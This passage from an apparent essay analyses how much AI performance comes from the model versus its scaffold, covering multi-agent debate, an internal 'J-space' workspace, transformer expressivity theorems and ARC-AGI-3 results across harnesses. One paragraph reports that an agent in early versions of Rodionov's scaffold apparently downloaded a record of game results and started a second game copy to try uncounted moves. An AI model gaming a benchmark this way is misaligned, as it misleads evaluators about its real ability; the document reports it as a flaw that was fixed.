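The table's row on reading shows the main difference from the older theories. In Hearsay-II, many narrow programs read the blackboard, and the combination was broader than any of them. A coding agent usually has one reader, which can already write code, translate, and answer questions about tax law. Builder could do nothing useful without its subordinates, whereas a coding agent stripped of its tools would still have a model that can discuss how to fix the bug. Minsky wanted to show how intelligence could come from parts that have none. A system built around a language model starts with a part that is already very capable, so its success is not evidence for his theory. AlphaGeometry is closer to what he had in mind because each of its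 parts is narrow, though one of them is a trained network.

### Societies of language models

Several researchers nevertheless took up Minsky's idea, using language models as the members. In *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), Mingchen Zhuge, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues connected language models to other networks, such as ones that interpret images, and had them all communicate in ordinary language. They could add a member without changing the others' code. Their largest society had 129 members, and they tried the approach on tasks such as answering questions about pictures and generating images.

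Yilun Du and colleagues used copies of a single model in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Each copy answered a question, read the other copies' answers, and revised its own. On a set of school mathematics problems, one copy got 77% right and three copies that debated for two rounds got 85%. But three copies that voted without communicating got 81%, so about half the improvement required no debate. Debating also took more computation than voting.

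Later experiments made the budgets equal. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) has three small models debate for three rounds and compares the result with a vote among nine independent answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics and by 6.6 on a broad test of knowledge. Teams of different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical ones. But debate did no better than the nine-answer vote, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents kept rereading one another's arguments.

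*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate with letting agents correct their own answers in isolation. On a set of hard general-knowledge questions, isolated correction did better for all three models tested, by about 3 to 6 points, and used less than half as many tokens. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) likewise finds that debate beats voting only slightly on average. *RedDebate* (2025), which studies unsafe replies rather than wrong answers, is a counterexample. Debate reduced unsafe replies more than self-criticism did, even when the self-critic could generate as many tokens as the debaters. But the self-critic was a single agent revising its own work, and independent agents with a vote might have done better than that.

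These results don't refute Minsky, because his agents have different jobs. Copies of one model have the same knowledge and much the same weaknesses, so they can get most of the gains of debate from repeated attempts. When team members have different tools or tasks, whether the team beats a single agent depends on the work.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler applied the idea of building intelligence from parts to an economy of AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that very capable AI could consist of "comprehensive AI services", each of which does a bounded task and then stops. He objected to the assumption that it would be one general agent with its own goals.

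The services are comprehensive because some of them develop new services. Suppose a customer needs translation between two languages that no existing service covers. One service collects examples, another trains a translator, and a third tests it. The resulting translator can only translate. If the collection can respond to any request in this way, it has general capability, although no single service does. Drexler observed that people call a child intelligent for learning well and an expert intelligent for performing well, and that AI developers routinely separate learning from performance. On Chollet's definition, most of the intelligence here would belong to the services that develop others, because those services acquire the new skills.

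AI development has only partly matched this picture. Companies do sell bounded services, but a single general model often runs many of them, as with OpenAI's subagents. Training a model on many subjects at once turned out to help with each of them, which favours using broad models as the parts. Drexler allowed for some of this, since he thought a service might need broad knowledge of the world to do a narrow job well. His theory still applies mainly to goals and limits. A scaffold can confine a broad network to one task, so the company's product is a service even if the network could do far more.

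### A debate inside one model

Two papers from 2026 looked for this kind of organization inside a model. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examined the text that reasoning models generate before answering, using 8,262 problems. The researchers had another language model count the places where this text resembled a conversation, such as a question followed by an answer or one point of view contradicting another. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produced such passages far more often than ordinary models from the same families, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the text. In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five "voices", including a sceptical one that rechecked assumptions.

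Kim and colleagues tested whether the conversation helped by altering the internal activity of a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They strengthened a pattern that accompanies words like "Oh!" in dialogue while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model's text became more conversational.

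In another experiment, a small model trained with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting still began to question and contradict itself. Models that first practised on written dialogues improved faster than those that first practised on monologues about the same problems. In one family of models, the scores partway through training were 40% with dialogues and 18% with monologues.

The evidence that conversation itself improves accuracy is mixed. Weakening the same internal pattern reduced disagreement between viewpoints by more than strengthening the pattern had increased it, yet accuracy fell only from 27.1% to 23.8%. If disagreement were the main cause of success, accuracy should have fallen further. The interventions also used small models and fairly simple tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) examined 15,282 answers from other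 small models and found that the habits reasoning training increased most were not those most closely associated with correct answers. Expressing uncertainty became much more common but was associated with slightly lower accuracy, while self-correction had a modest positive association with accuracy. These are correlations, and the study did not measure conversation as such.

The voices are also not agents in Minsky's sense, because one set of weights generates them all. They are closer to Du's debaters, but nobody wrote a scaffold to run the debate, and the transcript serves as the blackboard. Kim and colleagues do not take a position on whether the voices are a simulated group or a single mind that simulates one.

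### A workspace inside one network

The other paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), examines which internal states within the forward pass a network can put into words. For each layer, the Anthropic researchers calculated how a small change in activity would affect the chance of each possible token appearing then or later, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gave them a direction of activity for each token, which they could read, remove or exchange for another. They call the part of the network's activity made up of a few such directions the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activity at any layer.

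The researchers had selected these states only because the model could report them, but the states also turned out to affect its answers. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-space. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer became 6. Such swaps changed the answer as expected for 70% of 50 two-step questions.

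Other experiments tested whether many processes read the same contents, as workspace theory requires. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent together. Such replacements were less reliable across 16 kinds of question, working in 76 of 192 attempts, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. J-space is also small, holding only about six words at a time when the model read a list of unrelated words. Disabling the 1% of attention components that best relay J-space contents between tokens cut the rate at which the model reported artificially planted thoughts from 54% to 9%.

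Much of what the network does bypasses the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model worked with a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a French-language author, but it kept writing fluent Spanish. This is somewhat like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in that one process continues unaffected by a conclusion reached elsewhere in the system. But Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found encapsulated modules, and they point out that a network of this type has no obviously separate processors to compete for the workspace.

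Their method also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate to one another. The main experiments were on Anthropic's models, although a walkthrough on Hugging Face, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model. The paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

Dehaene and Naccache, whom Anthropic invited to comment, call the finding a landmark but don't think the match with the brain is complete. They wanted clearer evidence of sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace, which further experiments partly supplied. They also note that a forward pass runs in one direction, whereas activity in the brain's workspace keeps circulating, and that the model has no lasting memory of events.

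### Which side of the weights

Scaffolds supply some of what Dehaene and Naccache found missing. A log or memory file can serve as a record of events, and generated text lets the results of one forward pass influence the next. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space. The model got much worse at school mathematics if it had to answer at once, but the drop was much smaller if it could write out its working. They suggest that the written steps held what the J-space would otherwise have held.

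Claude can work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, and the J-space then contains "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. A model can also write "9" in its reasoning text and subtract 2 from that, or send the whole expression to a calculator through its scaffold. In each case, one part stores an intermediate result and another uses it. A theory that describes intelligence only in terms of parts and how they communicate fits all three arrangements equally well.

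Training may have produced specialized parts inside the network, so a follower of Minsky can't conclude that a scaffold is part of what is intelligent merely because intelligence needs such parts. The network also has a workspace of its own, but it holds six unrelated words, which is too little room for a long job to show that the scaffold is dispensable. Harpy and Hearsay-II both understood speech by combining knowledge of grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Harpy's designers began with separate bodies of knowledge, much as Hearsay-II's did, and then compiled them into one network. Only someone who inspected the two programs could tell where each one stored its knowledge.

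## What a loop and a memory add to a network in theory

Besides storing knowledge in different places, a network and a scaffolded system differ in how many steps they can take in sequence. Computer scientists have proved theorems about this difference, and some of the limits they found hold for any weights, so training can't remove them.

### A fixed number of layers

The theorems concern transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a transformer as a stack of layers. Each layer turns a list of vectors, one for each token, into a new list of the same length. To compute a token's new vector, a layer can use the vectors of earlier tokens, but only the versions produced by the layer below.

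The number of layers doesn't depend on the input, so ten tokens and ten thousand tokens pass through the same stack. The longer input gets more computation in total, but the extra work happens in parallel. If each step of a task depends on the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the network can carry out.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a certain type of circuit, built from threshold gates, can solve. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and tests whether the count is at least, or at most, some number. The number of gates in the circuit may grow with the length of the input, but no faster than a fixed power of that length. The longest path from input to output cannot exceed a fixed limit, however long the input is.

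The proof assumes that the number of binary digits in each of the network's internal values grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. That is enough to record a position in the input but not to pack a long input into one vector. Real networks use a fixed number of digits, such as 16 or 32, which is even more restrictive. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallel design that makes it practical to train transformers on a huge scale, and they suspect that any equally parallel design would share it.

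### Counting ones and shuffling cups

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. With a notepad, it is easy to work out the parity of 10110100 by writing down the answer so far after each bit:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit. A million bits would need a million steps, but the last step would be as easy as the first.

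Without a notepad, the network has to get the answer from all the bits at once. A threshold circuit can do this by counting. For each number k, one gate tests whether the string has at least k ones and another tests whether it has at most k. A second level of gates combines these tests to find the exact count, which is 4 here, and a final gate outputs 1 if the count is odd. The circuit has three levels however long the string is, so parity is in TC⁰. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a network computing parity in one pass. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) cites a 2020 proof that transformers cannot compute parity. But according to Merrill and Sabharwal, that proof covers only transformers with "hard" attention, in which a layer uses only the tokens it scores highest.

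Counting works for parity because the order of the bits doesn't matter. Order does matter when five cups in a row are rearranged by a thousand instructions, such as "swap the first two" or "move the last cup to the front", so counting the instructions of each type doesn't help to work out the cups' final order. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), researchers widely believe that this kind of problem lies outside TC⁰. A good parallel method combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, which reduces 1,000 to 500, then 250, and so on, and finishes in ten rounds. A million instructions need twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of instructions, but the network's number of layers is fixed. (Nobody has proved that there is no faster method.) With a notepad, the problem is nearly as easy as parity, because the cups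 have only 120 possible orders and each step needs only the current order and the next instruction.

The same arithmetic shows why the theorem is a poor guide to what a particular model can do. A 100-layer network could run twenty rounds if each took at most five layers, and a million instructions might not fit in its context window. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result applies only to sufficiently long inputs.

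### The number of steps as a resource

A model can use its own output as the notepad. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how much a transformer gains by generating intermediate tokens before it answers. The gain depends on how the number of these tokens grows with the input length, n.

| Intermediate tokens | When n is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
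|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | At most, problems that need very little memory |
| About n | About 1,000 | Any problem a finite automaton can solve, including parity and the cups |
| About n² | About 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in a time that is a fixed power of n |

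A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time and changes state according to a table. Tracking parity takes two states, and tracking five shuffled cups takes 120, one for each possible order. Letting a transformer generate a few extra tokens before it answers adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific problem that would be helped by a number of tokens logarithmic in the input length.

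Their results compare transformers with Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that follows a table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. Let TIME(t) be the problems a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) the problems a transformer can solve with about t intermediate tokens ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Then, leaving out some logarithmic factors,

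TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". In other words, a transformer needs only about one token for each step of the Turing machine. The machine may need many more steps to imitate the transformer, because each new token can depend on all the earlier ones. The left-hand result requires some small changes to the standard transformer design and shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also doubt that anyone could afford the longer runs with a large model.

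Le and colleagues proved that even a slight increase in the number of tokens makes more problems solvable, provided there are at least as many tokens as input symbols. For example, some problems with n input symbols are solvable with about n^1.01 tokens but not with about n. Earlier work had shown that Turing machines can solve more problems if they have more time. Translating that result directly into tokens shows only that t⁹ tokens can solve more problems than t tokens, because each translation between time and tokens loses efficiency. Le and colleagues narrowed this gap by adding filler symbols to the input, which makes the same amount of work smaller relative to the input's length.

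### A language model as the processor of a computer

A universal Turing machine can run any algorithm if its tape contains a suitable description of that algorithm. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an existing language model could simulate such a machine when given an external memory, without any change to its weights. The model was Google's 540-billion-parameter Flan-U-PaLM, and the machine was U₁₅,₂, which has 15 states and two symbols.

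The memory is a list of named entries. It has an entry for each tape cell in use, one for the machine's current position on the tape, and one for the next prompt. It also stores 15 prompts, one for each state.

The controlling code fetches the next prompt, inserts the symbol at the current position, and sends the result to the model. It then searches the reply for instructions in a fixed format, updates the memory accordingly, and repeats until the next instruction is "halt". Schuurmans limited the code to operations that a finite automaton can perform, so that the system's universality wouldn't come from the code.

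The model selects one of two actions. The prompt for state A amounts to "write 0, move right and go to state B, but if the symbol is 1, write 1, move right and stay in state A". Suppose the machine is in state A at cell 42, which contains 0. The model should return the first action. The code then writes 0 in cell 42, sets the position to 43, and uses state B's prompt next.

There are only 29 cases, because one of the 15 states does the same thing for both symbols. Schuurmans set the model to choose the most probable token every time, so that a given prompt always produced the same reply, and checked all 29. Since all the replies were correct, the simulation stays correct however long it runs. Some other models failed, though, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable results from prompts with an explicit "else" clause.

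The model does very little here, because each prompt lists the possible actions and includes worked examples of similar choices. A few lines of ordinary code could do the same task as the 540-billion-parameter model.

### Universality from generation alone

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) conceded in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that the code for interpreting the model's replies weakened the earlier result. They instead used a Lag system, an old theoretical model of computation that works on a string of symbols. At each step, it reads the first two symbols, looks up the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. Symbols it copies to the end eventually return to the front, so the string can serve as a memory.

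The team built a Lag system that simulates U₁₅,₂ with 2,027 rules and put them all in a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model applied every rule correctly. Sixteen of the rules add two symbols instead of one. Without them, the string could never get longer and the system wouldn't be universal.

Schuurmans and colleagues describe the model as unaided, but this isn't quite ordinary generation. Normally each new token directly follows the text the model has just processed. Here the model gets two symbols from the front of the string, and its output goes to the far end, which might be millions of symbols away. The model therefore still needs a very small scaffold to store the string, move along it, and supply the rules again with every call.

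The result is also compatible with Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 conclusion that transformers aren't universal in practice. That conclusion was about a single pass, whereas Schuurmans and colleagues allow any number of passes and a string of any length.

### Why universality is not general intelligence

These constructions support the view that abilities can belong to the whole system. Schuurmans points out that a model with a limited context window is equivalent to a finite automaton if its output is deterministic. A list of stored entries can't compute anything by itself. When a loop connects the model to the list, the combined system can run any algorithm, which neither part can do alone.

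But a very simple system can run any algorithm. U₁₅,₂ can do it with a table of 30 entries, which nobody would call intelligent. The proof by Schuurmans and colleagues also applies to a 4-gram model, which chooses each symbol by looking up the previous three.

The network itself doesn't even need training. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) used networks with random weights. They trained one extra network to translate a Lag system's symbols into inputs for the random network, and another to translate the outputs back. With these, various random networks applied all 1,857 rules of a slightly smaller universal system. The translators may perform some of the computation, which makes the result less striking than it sounds. Still, if a lookup table and a mostly untrained system can both be universal, universality can't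 be what people mean by general intelligence.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model more "programmable", meaning that people can more easily get it to do what they want, but doesn't expand what it can compute. They also argue that a language model's failure at planning or reasoning doesn't reveal an inherent computational limit, because some prompt would produce the right behaviour. That is true if the model has unlimited memory, but the prompt might have to contain a complete planning program, in which case the person who wrote the program would deserve the credit for the planning.

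Programmability is much closer than universality to what people value in these systems. With the same loop and unlimited memory, Gemini and a suitable 4-gram model can both run any algorithm. But a user can ask Gemini in six words to fix failing tests, whereas the 4-gram model would need the whole procedure written as code. Since the loop and the memory are the same, the difference must come from the weights, which supports the view that intelligence is in the network.

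A defender of the system could reply that long chains of reasoning still require a loop and a memory, even if these aren't enough for intelligence. This seems right, and most people likewise need paper to multiply two 20-digit numbers. But ordinary token-by-token generation already provides both, with the text so far as the memory. Merrill and Sabharwal's results on intermediate tokens therefore show how a model differs from a single pass of its network. They don't show that a model needs a scaffold, since it can write out the parity of a long string by itself until its context window is full.

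In these theorems, a scaffold adds only room for more notes. The limit this removes is already remote, since a million-token window with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different contents. A laptop's memory is finite too. Mistakes are a more immediate problem, and the proofs assume the model makes none. If a model followed each instruction about the cups correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would follow a thousand instructions without a mistake only about 37% of the time. A scaffold that tracked the cups in ordinary code would avoid those mistakes, even if the model's context window had plenty of room left.

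## One model, several scaffolds: the ARC-AGI-3 results

We can learn little from the theorems about how much a scaffold adds in practice. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. Several groups have run the same models on these games in very different scaffolds, so we can compare scores when only the model or only the scaffold changes.

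### The games and the score

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and the grid changes. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two finished it.

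Anyone can play the 25 public games online. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, the semi-private set, through their providers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps 55 more fully private for its competition.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, compared with people playing for the first time. If h is the human baseline for a level (roughly the median among people who completed it) and a is the number of actions the AI took, the level score is

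S = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets a quarter of the credit. (The paper's own equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.) In a game's score, level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Here is an invented game with five levels:

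| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5 |

The weighted average is 7.06 out of 15, or 47%. The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10 out of 15 here. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

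Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning, reading notes or running code. A scaffold that lets a model try out a plan in a simulation can therefore raise the model's score by using more computation. In official tests, ARC Prize also stops a run that takes more than five times the human median number of actions on a level, so a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later levels, which account for most of the score.

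### The rule against harnesses

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, ARC Prize announced that official scores would not use a harness, because it wanted to measure developer-aware generalization. It also released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' actions, to show how easily a designer who knows the games can defeat that aim.

ARC Prize also had experimental evidence. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On BP35 it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that the model could perceive the grids well enough, since it needed only the right strategy to win TR87. It also concluded that specially engineered harnesses are a poor measure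 of progress towards AGI, because gains on games their designers have seen don't carry over to new ones.

The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. The researchers had worked with three other games, so TR87 and BP35 were both new tests of the Duke harness, which carried over to TR87 but failed on BP35. Stronger models have since finished BP35 in other scaffolds, which suggests that the failure was partly due to Opus 4.6.

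The official tests also used a minimal scaffold. The system prompt includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Software has to carry that reply forward, extract the chosen action and send the next grid. The model's replies serve as its notes. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now calls this scaffold the Standard harness.

### What the minimal harness threw away

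In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol gradually lost its record of earlier moves.

OpenAI reran the public games, retaining the reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

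This is good evidence that the scaffold matters, since the model and the games were the same and neither setting contains any information about puzzles. But OpenAI was testing its own model with features it sells, and a model that wasn't trained to use retained reasoning might gain less.

### Astra in both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in the Standard harness and in a second one, the Provider Adapter, which retains hidden reasoning and uses compaction. It tested the model in each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

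| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

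Effort level hardly affects Astra's score with the adapter. In the Standard harness, it changes the score by up to 45 points, presumably because a model that reasons at length on each turn can partly make up for what it has forgotten. How much the adapter adds to Astra's score therefore depends on the effort level.

The adapter also cost less at every level, so its higher scores didn't come from spending more on computation. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, counting both public and semi-private games.

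Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run, so some of this may be chance. The harness also keeps the model's visible replies but discards its hidden reasoning. With no reasoning effort, the model may put more of its thinking into the replies, so that less of it is lost. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation.

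ARC Prize now reports both scores for models it tests this way. It says the Standard harness compares all models through one interface, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it. This departs from the March rule but is consistent with the reason for it, because the adapter contains no strategies for these games.

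The adapter may also allow a fairer comparison with people, since it restores much of the short-term memory that the Standard harness removes, without adding a code interpreter. ARC Prize gave its human testers no code interpreter or scratch pad, so it treats scores from scaffolds with such tools as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

### Dividing the credit

OpenAI's announcement of Astra lists its 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. A footnote explains that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, with the two changed settings. The difference of 92.1 points therefore combines the effect of a better model with that of a better scaffold. Separating them takes four scores from the same games:

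| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | x |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's report on Astra gives no semi-private score for Sol with the adapter, so x stands for it. If we change the model first, the model adds 54.9 points and the adapter then adds 37.2. If we change the harness first, the adapter adds x − 7.8 and the model adds 99.9 − x. There is no reason to prefer one order, so a common solution, known as the Shapley value, is to average them:

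model's credit = 77.4 − x/2

adapter's credit = 14.7 + x/2

OpenAI's test on the public games gives some idea of what x might be.

| Assumption about Sol | x | Model's credit | Adapter's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adapter doesn't help it | 7.8% | 73.5 | 18.6 |
| The adapter multiplies its score as on the public games | 22.5% | 66.2 | 25.9 |
| The adapter adds 25 points, as on the public games | 32.8% | 61.0 | 31.1 |

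The model gets most of the credit in every row. It gets more than the scaffold if the new model in the old scaffold scores higher than the old model in the new scaffold. The two shares would be equal only if x were 62.7%, Astra's score in the Standard harness. Sol is unlikely to score that high on the semi-private games, because it scored 38.3% with these features on the public ones.

The result also depends on which scores go into the table. If we use Astra's scores at low effort, 17.5% and 98.0%, and assume that x is 32.8%, the adapter gets about 53 points of credit and the model about 37. The comparison is uneven because 7.8% is Sol's best score at any effort. But it shows that a claim like "two-thirds of the improvement came from the model" holds only for a particular starting point.

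### Scaffolds that let the model write code

The adapter adds only memory. Other groups have also given models files, a command line and Python. The Duke team's later scaffold, described in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is one of the simplest. After every action, it adds the move, the model's plan and the resulting grid to a log file. The model can then search the log or write programs to analyse it.

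The team compared this with an otherwise similar coding agent that had no log, giving each agent 500 actions per game. The log raised scores on the public games by an average of 18 points across three models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. In m0r0, a maze in which the player steers two blocks, the average rose from 34.2% to 100%, but the log made little difference in games where the current grid shows nearly everything the player needs to know.

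The team also removed tools one at a time. When GPT-5.5 had the log but could only read files, it scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised this to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and file editing to 41.2%. So GPT-5.5 did about as well with only the log as with only the tools, and the large gain came from having both.

Changing the model made a bigger difference. In the same scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 82.1% when the team kept the better of two runs for each game, while GPT-5.5 scored 60.1% with the best of five. GPT-5.5's best-of-five score was 19 points above its average, so a single run is weak evidence.

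Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tried a more elaborate design. The agent writes a simulator of the game in Python, checks that it reproduces every grid seen so far, simplifies the code, and tests plans in the simulator before making real moves. On the public games, this scored 41.3% with GPT-5.4 and 58.1% with GPT-5.5. (When Fox and colleagues rescored the GPT-5.5 runs with their limit of 500 actions, the figure fell to 45.1%, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.)

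A scaffold can also produce a score that has little to do with intelligence. In early versions of this one, the agent could find out which game it was playing and search the web. In one run it appears to have downloaded a record of the game's results, and in another it seems to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves that didn't count. Rodionov blocked these routes and discarded the scores.

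*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of the design to find out which parts mattered. All four could run code. The simplest only had to keep a written description of the game. The second added a simulator, the third also had prompts to simplify it, and the fourth also had a fixed structure for the code and programs to check it. Each version ran with two models at two effort levels.

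Every version improved with the better model and with more effort. The average across the four versions rose from 34.4% with the weakest combination of model and effort to 72.5% with the strongest. Within any one combination, the best and worst versions differed by 5 to 14.5 points. The version with checking always came first, but it used two to three times as many tokens as the simplest. Requiring a simulator without the checks made GPT-5.5 slightly worse, perhaps because maintaining the simulator took effort away from the game.

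Scores are available for all four combinations of the two models and two scaffolds, so the gain can be divided between model and scaffold. At the higher effort level, the score rose from 40.7% for GPT-5.4 with a written description to 74.8% for GPT-5.5 with the full set of checks. Averaging over the two possible orders, changing the model first or the scaffold first, attributes about 26 points of the gain to the model and 8 to the scaffold. The scaffold's share is small partly because the starting point was already a capable coding agent.

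Rodionov later ran GPT-5.6 Sol in updated versions of the simplest and fullest designs. These runs and OpenAI's test give four scores for one model on the same 25 games.

| Scaffold around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning retained, with compaction | 38.3% |
| Coding agent that keeps a written description | 96.0% |
| Coding agent with simulator, simplification and checks | 98.8% |

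The four tests had different limits on the number of actions, and Sol came out after the games became public, so it may have trained on material about them. Still, contamination alone can't explain the difference between 13.3% and 96.0%, because Sol had the same weights in every test. Most of the gain came from basic, general-purpose scaffolding. More elaborate scaffolding added fewer than 3 points, although the score was already close to 100%.

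These results could reverse the earlier division of credit. If Sol in a coding scaffold also scored 96% on the semi-private games, and Astra 100%, replacing the adapter with that scaffold in the table would give about 63 points to the scaffold and 29 to the model. The lack of a coding scaffold would then seem a better explanation for Sol's failure in the Standard harness than a lack of ability. But the same kind of coding agent was not enough for GPT-5.4, which reached at most 54% in Rodionov's main study.

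### The 30% and 100% scores for Claude Opus 5

The largest advertised gap is for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's official score as 30.16%. NVIDIA reports 100% for the same model in a system called AVO. In the headline summary of its post, NVIDIA says that AVO raised the model from a 30% baseline, but in the body it warns that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution.

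The two scores almost certainly come from different games. NVIDIA used the 25 public ones. ARC Prize doesn't say on its Opus 5 page which set it used, but the *ARC-AGI-3* paper rules out public-set scores on the official leaderboard, so it was probably the semi-private set. The reasoning effort also differed.

The same problem affects Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. The company compares its Opus 5 result with the 30.16% and concludes that a good deal of intelligence "gets left on the table without a harness". It mentions 25 games, which suggests it used the public set. It calls its harness minimal, but the harness borrows its log and tools from PRO-LONG, which the Duke team developed partly on ARC-AGI-3.

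ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of whether the public games are easier. In its paper, it calls them "materially easier" than the private ones, but in its later testing policy it says they are harder than the semi-private ones. If the paper is right, easier games account for some of the gap between 30% and 100%. If the policy is right, Opus 5 would score below 30% on the public games in the Standard harness, and the scaffolds have raised scores by more than the comparison suggests. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper better, but Sol is only one model.

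The difference in difficulty probably isn't large enough to explain most of the gap. When ARC Prize verifies outside submissions, it expects their scores on the two sets to be within 15 points of each other, and the gap for Opus 5 is 70. A 15-point difference wouldn't overturn the first division of credit between Sol and Astra either, since adding 15 points to Sol's 38.3% would still leave it below 62.7%.

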